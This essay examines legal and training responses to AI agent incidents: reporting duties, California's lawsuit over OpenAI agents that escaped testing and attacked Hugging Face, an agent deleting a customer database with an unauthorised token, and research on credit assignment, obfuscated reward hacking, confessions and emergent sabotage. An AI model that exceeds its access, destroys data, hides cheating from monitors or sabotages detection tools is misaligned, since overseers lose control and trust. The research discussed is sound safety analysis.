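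PocketOS could not have used the directive even if it had been a European company with a newer agent. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A person whose agent deleted family photographs would be in a better position than a company that lost its customers' bookings. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims, which companies could have used, but withdrew it in 2025.

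### Who has to report an incident

Disclosure helps only if somebody knows an incident happened. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of establishing a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

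This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, Article 73 will have little effect. Even then, an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, because that category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

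Under a separate duty, in force since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

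California has its own reporting law for developers of frontier models, SB 53, which normally gives them 15 days to report an incident. Its main category for loss of control over a model covers only events that cause death or bodily injury, though another category covers models that deceive their developers in certain dangerous ways. An agent that breaks out of a test and copies another company's data may therefore not trigger a report, even though that kind of warning would help prevent worse incidents.

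### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

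The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out the protections it gives its public models, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. This argument concerns the company's decisions, so it does not depend on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's timeline supports part of the argument, since staff knew about the message board before testing resumed. A company usually cannot escape liability by arguing that one department failed to tell another.

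OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either account.

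Pusateri's first point resembles the substitution test, but courts are less willing to excuse a bad practice because it is common. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. The case did not involve the laws California is using now, but a judge may well find the comparison persuasive.

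California's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, largely avoid the division of blame, because the state doesn't have to work out how much of Hugging Face's loss came from OpenAI and how much from Hugging Face's own weaknesses. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI return improperly obtained money and profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders and the return of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

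The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* describes an earlier suit, from June 2026, over ChatGPT's alleged part in suicides and shootings. The suit includes claims for negligence and product liability. For those claims, Florida will probably have to address the ordinary questions of causation, including what part each user's own decisions played.

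### The chairman's view of tools

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, takes a position close to that of AB 316. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it. He also said that when companies had claimed an AI escaped human control, the records later showed it following instructions.

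That comparison does not fit the PocketOS agent, which nobody had told to delete anything. It fits the agents at Hugging Face only loosely, since many of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds. But Ferguson's argument doesn't depend on the comparison. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite that nobody ordered, and a company can likewise be liable for an agent that disobeys it. Brinsa also says that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. This understates the agent's fault, because nobody gave it the token.

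Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests a narrower view than they do. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable just because others could misuse a product that also has lawful uses. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Under this approach, a developer might be held liable more readily for its promises about an agent than for the agent's mistakes.

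Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the organisation whose staff helped to examine the Hugging Face attack. Fewer outside investigators may agree to help in future if doing so can make them targets. He also describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents are not independent of their creators but thinks that hacking laws fit them badly. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer intentionally, so it may not apply to anyone if an agent breaks in and no human intended it to. Consumer protection law can apply to a company that was careless or misleading, even if nobody there intended the break-in.

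### The cheapest precaution or the worst fault

The lawyer Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for considering who could have avoided an accident most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent accidents, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and precautions combined. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the state's lawsuit, makes a similar point when it objects to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

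An invented platform with 10,000 customers shows how Calabresi's approach differs from dividing a loss by fault. Each customer has a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 to an agent's deletion, an expected loss of $100. Customers could prevent it by storing tokens safely, which would cost $50 each, or $500,000 in total. The platform could also prevent it by delaying deletions, which would cost $50,000 in total. Under Hand's comparison, a customer who stores a token carelessly and a platform that doesn't delay deletions are both negligent, so a court would split the loss between them. Calabresi's approach puts the whole loss on the platform because it can protect everyone for a tenth of the cost.

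The argument from cost is especially strong for agents because a court can apply it without deciding what an agent intended. It also covers cases where nobody was at fault. If every company behaved reasonably and the agent still deleted the data, the argument from fault would leave the loss with the victim.

But the cheapest precaution is often obvious only after the incident. Railway announced its deletion delay a week after the PocketOS deletion, which makes the precaution look easy, but a judge would have to ask how it looked before anyone had lost a database that way. A party may also be able to prevent one harm more cheaply than anyone else, but not another. A delay allows a deletion to be undone, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the same token to copy customers' data. Operators therefore still need a reason to store tokens safely, and they would have less of one if the platform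 always paid for the damage.

A strict version of Calabresi's approach can also seem unfair. A customer who ignored a clear warning about a token would pay nothing if the platform could have prevented the loss at lower cost than the customer could. Most people would find that hard to accept, including the other customers, who would pay for the loss through higher prices.

Cost seems to be the better guide when a legislature writes rules in advance for a whole class of products, but fault seems better when a court divides one loss among companies that already knew their duties. Joint and several liability lets a legal system use both. The victim collects from whichever company can pay, and the companies then argue about fault among themselves.

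Neither principle will have much effect between businesses whose contracts override it. A platform that has capped its liability at a few months' fees has little financial reason to build a $50,000 delay for its customers' sake, whoever a court would otherwise have blamed. A legislature that wanted the delay might do better to require it directly.

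## Whether blame should shape how agents are trained

A court can give a company reasons to be careful, but it can't influence an agent in the same way. To change what the agent does, its developer has to retrain the model, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The score is normally given only at the end, after many steps by one or more agents. Credit assignment means working out which steps or agents were responsible for the score. This is much the same problem as assigning blame after an incident, except that a wrong answer changes how the model behaves everywhere.

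### Sharing a reward among agents

Suppose two agents look after a database. The team's reward is 0 on a normal day and −1 if the data disappears. One agent deletes the database while the other is listing files. If both receive the team's reward, each gets −1, and training discourages listing files as strongly as deleting databases. The difference between the two actions would emerge over many runs, because listing files usually does no harm, but with a large team this could take a very long time.

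A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had taken some default action instead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

Here r is the team's reward, s the situation, u everyone's actions, u⁻ᵃ the actions of everyone except agent a, and cᵃ agent a's default action. If the default is to ask the user, the agent that deleted the database gets −1 − 0 = −1, and the agent that listed files gets −1 − (−1) = 0. An agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward, because its action doesn't affect the second term.

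This is the but-for test in numerical form, and it fails in the same way when causes are redundant. If both agents had sent the deletion command, each would get −1 − (−1) = 0, and neither would learn anything. Somebody also has to choose the default action and simulate the alternative for every agent.

Foerster and colleagues avoid both chores with a method called COMA. They train a second network, the critic, to predict the team's future reward from the whole situation and everyone's actions. They then compare the action an agent took with the average over all the actions it might have taken:

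Aᵃ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

Q is the critic's prediction, πᵃ(u′) is the probability that agent a takes action u′, and the sum over all its possible actions is the counterfactual baseline. If an agent deletes the database 5% of the time, for a reward of −1, and otherwise asks the user, for a reward of 0, its baseline is −0.05. Deleting then scores −0.95 and asking scores +0.05. Weighted by their probabilities, the two scores average zero, which is why the baseline makes training less noisy without biasing it.

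Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In four kinds of battle, its average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the same method with an ordinary baseline. Researchers still build on COMA, for instance in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

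A StarCraft unit has a short list of possible actions, but a language model can write any message, so nobody can average over all its possible actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore returns to a simpler method, which removes one agent's contribution, keeps the others fixed and checks how the result changes. Research on teams of language models is still scarce. Of the 69 papers in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, only six deal with several agents.

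### From failure attribution to rewards

GRPO, a common way to train language-model agents, has the model attempt the same task several times, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and gives every step in an attempt the same credit or penalty. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses. First, GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, which happened in 59% to 64% of the groups in the paper's early runs. Second, when one attempt fails, GRPO penalises its good steps as much as its mistake. Long runs contain many good steps. *InT* (2026) found that in failed attempts at reasoning problems, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes training runs in which teams took up to 1,500 steps.

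Failure attribution looks like the obvious remedy. The most complete proposal comes from Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, who treat successes and failures differently. After a success, they divide the team's score among the agents by Shapley value, φ, and then divide each agent's share among its k messages:

reward for a message = φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)]

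A judge gives each message a label s of +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it advanced the agent's contribution. The average of those labels is s̄, and λ controls how much the labels matter. If λ is 0.5, an agent with a share of 0.6 that sent one useful message and two neutral ones would get 0.4 for the useful message and 0.1 for each of the others.

After a failure there is no credit to divide, so a judge looks for the first harmful message, and training teaches the model to prefer a better message at that point. Yang and colleagues insist on judging later messages separately, because an agent that tries to repair another's error should not be penalised for it. The design is sensible in theory, but they ran no experiments. Because it uses Shapley values, an agent's share also may not improve when its behaviour does, as the earlier section explained.

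*AgenTracer* uses rewards to train the model that finds the errors, not the agents that made them. Half of the reward is for naming the right agent and half for naming a step close to the right one, so a guess that is one step off still earns about 61% of the second half. The agents receive the diagnosis only as text before their next attempt. This feedback raised the scores of three existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, whereas one older feedback method made an agent system worse. Because training changes only the weights of the error-finding model, a wrong diagnosis could spoil one attempt but would not damage the agents' underlying models.

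Other researchers have trained the agents themselves. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, which trains a planner and the workers it directs. Each worker's reward depends partly on the team's result and partly on how that result changes when the worker is removed from the record. The paper calls this a Shapley method, but it removes only one worker at a time, which makes it a difference reward. Two workers who both found the crucial fact would therefore get no individual credit. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, while the best method that rewarded all agents equally averaged 30.81. The share of worker calls that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. A single model plays every role, so penalizing a careless worker also changes the planner.

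Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, locate the error in a failed run with reruns instead of a judge. They restart the run from its middle step and give the agent up to three attempts to finish. If any attempt succeeds, they search the later half for the error, and otherwise the earlier half. They repeat this until one step is left. Training then penalises that step, and everything after it, more heavily. The method found the right step in 66.8% of failed runs on one set of competition problems, against 32.6% for random choice. Average scores rose only from 59.4 to 60.7 with one model and from 71.9 to 72.6 with another.

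Three continuations are a small sample. If the agent would recover from a given point 20% of the time, all three fail in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases, and the search then moves to the earlier half and identifies something harmless as the cause. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in highly random settings, and they tested the method only on mathematics, science questions and code.

The largest gains belong to FAULT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, in which the model diagnoses itself. It works in three stages:

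1. After each run, the model lists its own errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation. A program rejects any error whose quotation does not appear in that step.
2. The researchers estimate how costly each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.
3. Training spreads a limited penalty over the steps the model named, in proportion to those costs. The penalty is always smaller than the gap between success and failure, so no step in a successful run scores worse than a step in a failed one.

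On simulated household tasks of up to 30 steps, FAULT succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a rival method that started from the same model and compares steps taken in similar situations. On search questions with at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8, slightly below the rival's 46.5, presumably because with so few steps the final score is already enough to identify roughly the right one.

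In these experiments, as in the datasets for log-reading judges, failure means a wrong answer or an unfinished task, and none of them involved anything like a stray access token. The results show that attribution can make agents more competent. They don't test whether it would make agents more restrained, and the experiments on cheating described below are less encouraging about that.

### When training penalises the wrong step

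FAULT gave its heaviest penalty to the step that an independent judge considered decisive in only 82 of 300 failed runs (27%), but the training still worked. This is possible because a judge that is usually wrong can still penalise the faulty step more often than any other. Suppose a failed run has ten steps, one of them faulty, and a judge picks the right one 30% of the time, which is roughly what the better methods manage on long logs. If the judge spreads its mistakes evenly, it penalises each of the other nine steps in about 8% of such runs (70% ÷ 9). It therefore penalises the faulty step nearly four times as often as any other, even though 70% of its penalties are misplaced.

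Learning depends on the gap between the two rates, which is about 22 percentage points here and would be 100 for a perfect judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general formula for a program that marks whole answers right or wrong, in which mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false alarm rate minus the miss rate. For steps, the formula gives 1 − 0.08 − 0.70, or 0.22 again. Training would be slow but would go in the right direction.

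This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose they all fall on the agent that checks facts, because errors first become visible there. Xia and colleagues found this bias in several attribution methods. The judge would still penalise the real error in 30% of failed runs, but it would penalise checking in the other 70%. Training would then discourage checking facts more than inventing them, and more data would only make this worse.

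In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately corrupted marking program to compare the effects of random and patterned mistakes. Random mistakes slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the program rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models dropped the format and went on improving. Wrongly accepting answers that fit a pattern did far more damage. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed, the models learned to say it and stopped improving. When the word was "python", they learned to write imaginary code with an invented result, and their real accuracy fell almost to zero. The program's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this, because the models had not yet learned to trigger the errors.

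In those experiments, it was safer to punish a correct answer by mistake than to reward a wrong one. I would qualify that for agents. The models lost nothing by giving up a format, but if the judge wrongly penalises an agent for checking a fact or stopping to ask the user, the agent learns to give up a valuable behaviour.

Reruns also produce systematic errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a bad step scores high if the model usually corrects itself later, and a good step scores low if the model usually makes mistakes afterwards. An agent that deletes volumes without checking them first would score well for the deletion if someone on the platform could always restore them.

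A developer can limit the harm by letting the judge spread blame across several steps. Research by In and colleagues found that repeated readings of one log reflect the range of plausible explanations, so training could divide the penalty according to how often the judge selects each step. This helps when readings differ because several explanations are plausible, but not when every reading shares the same bias. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) also objects that attribution requires extra models, labels or runs and can still be wrong.

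### Penalties on written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning often state that they are about to cheat, and penalising those statements can train them to hide the intention while they continue to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks where it could pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. A second model monitored its reasoning and flagged any intention to cheat. A light penalty for flagged reasoning helped. Under stronger pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor could no longer detect it.

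Google accidentally did something similar in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success if Google had counted only those. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason for not penalising its models' written reasoning.

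The two cases had the same result, although one was an experiment and the other a mistake, because a penalty on reasoning makes the model less likely to write that kind of reasoning. The penalty reduces cheating only to the extent that the model needs to write about cheating before doing it. This is the same patterned mistake as in the arithmetic experiments, since a run in which the model cheats without mentioning it scores as well as an honest run.

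Investigators lose the most when training penalises agents for what they say in their reasoning. The outsiders who examined the attack on Hugging Face learned the agents' goals largely from reasoning in which the agents discussed cheating quite openly. If OpenAI's training had penalised such remarks, the agents might still have attacked but left much less evidence of their goals.

### Rewarding honest reports

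Ordinary training can also penalise honesty after an incident. If an agent deletes a database and then tells the user what it did, GRPO gives the report the same penalty as the deletion. Liang and colleagues' method is harsher, because it applies a heavier penalty to everything after the fatal step. An agent that concealed the damage well enough to pass the final check would score better than one that reported it.

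Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI separated the reward for honesty from the reward for the main answer in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

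In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and confessing did not stop the misbehaviour. In many of the cases without a confession, the model seems to have failed to recognise its own misbehaviour, a problem that rewarding honesty cannot fix.

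FAULT, the closest thing to a successor in agent training, handles the same problem differently. Its penalties depend on what the model admits, which gives the model a reason to admit less. To keep it from learning to do so, Zhu and colleagues neither reward nor penalise the text of the model's diagnosis. Training may still indirectly favour mistakes that the model fails to notice, because those go unpenalised. The researchers saw no sign of this over 160 rounds of training, and by one measure the share of known errors that the model reported rose from 66% to 71%. But this was a single training run on household chores, where a model has little to gain from hiding anything.

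### Testing the analogy with just culture

Separate rewards for work and for honesty resemble just culture, which protects the report while still dealing with the act. The case for protecting people who report rests on roughly these premises:

1. They know things about their mistakes that the organisation does not.
2. They will keep quiet if reporting leads to punishment.
3. The organisation can protect a report without excusing recklessness.
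4. Punishing honest mistakes does not prevent them.

Agents know less about their own mistakes than people do. A nurse may be the only witness to a wrong dose, whereas an agent's actions are normally logged, and its later account adds little. But the reasoning an agent writes before acting can reveal an intention that the action alone does not. If this were the only consideration, developers would protect reasoning first and confessions second.

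The premise that punishment leads to silence holds for models too, but the explanation does not require them to feel fear. Penalties make the penalised text rarer, and admissions disappeared in the OpenAI and Google results, just as a safety manager would expect from frightened staff.

A model's confession is easier to protect than an employee's, because an employee can hardly believe that a manager will forget it when considering promotions. A developer can write the training program so that confessions do not affect penalties, but must then keep the two separate. If engineers use confessions to choose which runs to penalise, confessing can lead to a penalty, and over enough rounds of training the confessions could become unreliable, as the reasoning did. Using them to find and repair a faulty test does not carry this risk.

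The analogy between disciplining people and training agents fails for honest mistakes. Disciplining a nurse for a slip does little good because she did not choose to make it. Training does not work through choice, so a penalty can make innocent misreadings of an error message rarer, just as it can for deliberate violations, and it does no one an injustice. Developers therefore have no reason to exempt honest mistakes from training, as long as they penalize the mistake and not the report of it.

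Even so, an experiment at Anthropic suggests that a developer can't ignore the difference between an error and a violation. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Getting a reward this way, without doing the task as intended, is called reward hacking. The model learned to cheat, and its other behaviour also got worse, although nothing had rewarded that. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

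The researchers then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, changing a line in the model's training instructions to say that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that cheats with permission learns only to cheat in that setting. The same action can have quite different effects on a model's character depending on whether the instructions forbade it.

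This differs from just culture, which forgives violations afterwards but never announces in advance that they are acceptable. It still has an uncomfortable implication for training on blame. If attribution is 30% accurate, 70% of violations escape the penalty, and those in successful runs are rewarded. A strict rule with patchy enforcement is close to the condition in which Anthropic's model became misaligned. Nobody seems to have tested whether unreliable penalties lead to the same generalisation, and this would be well worth testing before anyone trains agents on real incidents.

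Inoculation stops the damage from spreading but doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer still has to fix the test that rewarded it. An operator also couldn't use it on a live system, because telling an agent that deletions are acceptable would encourage them.

### Retraining the model or repairing the tools

After the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic could in principle have trained its model not to use tokens that nobody had given it. That training would improve the model's behavior on every platform, including those whose owners have never thought about deletions, whereas Railway's 48-hour delay protects only Railway's customers. Dhuri's tests of a later Claude model are consistent with such an improvement, though he also used a different coding tool.

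Training's wide reach is also a danger, because a wrong diagnosis affects every copy of the model, whereas in a postmortem it leads to one useless repair. In a hypothetical example, a model carries out 10 million tasks a day, and training on deletions makes it refuse a legitimate request in one task out of 10,000. That would cause 1,000 new failures a day, spread across so many operators that none would notice a pattern. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that side effects can also appear in behaviour that seems unrelated to the training.

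One incident is a poor reason to take that risk. Without rerunning the task, nobody can tell whether the deletion was typical of the agent, or whether the model contributed more than the coding tool did. The developer might be changing a model that millions of people use, even though the fault lies mostly elsewhere.

I think changing permissions and tools should come before retraining. Restricting an access token or adding a delay before deletions takes days to implement, works on people and every model, and does not depend on having blamed the right step. These changes are also easy to reverse if they become a nuisance. Retraining takes longer, and only the developer can do it, usually without the operator's logs.

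Repairs alone are not enough against an agent that looks for ways round them, as OpenAI's agents did after the company repaired its software store. The agents' tendency to look for such ways also needed to change. Even then, it may be best to change the training tasks and rewards before penalising particular acts. If some training tasks are impossible, as many of OpenAI's test tasks were, and stopping to report the problem earns the same zero as any other failure, the model can only gain by trying something forbidden. Giving some reward for a justified "this cannot be done" would remove that pressure without anyone having to decide which of 700 agents was to blame.

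When a developer retrains a model, real incidents are probably more useful for testing it than for training it. *CausalFlow* (2026) turns failed runs into pairs of bad and corrected steps for training, which makes good use of scarce failures. But a model trained on the PocketOS incident may learn only to leave Railway volumes alone. The developer could instead keep a reconstruction of the incident out of training and run it a few hundred times before and after, with the platform and the error message changed. The developer could then tell whether the model has stopped using other people's tokens or has only learned to recognise this incident.
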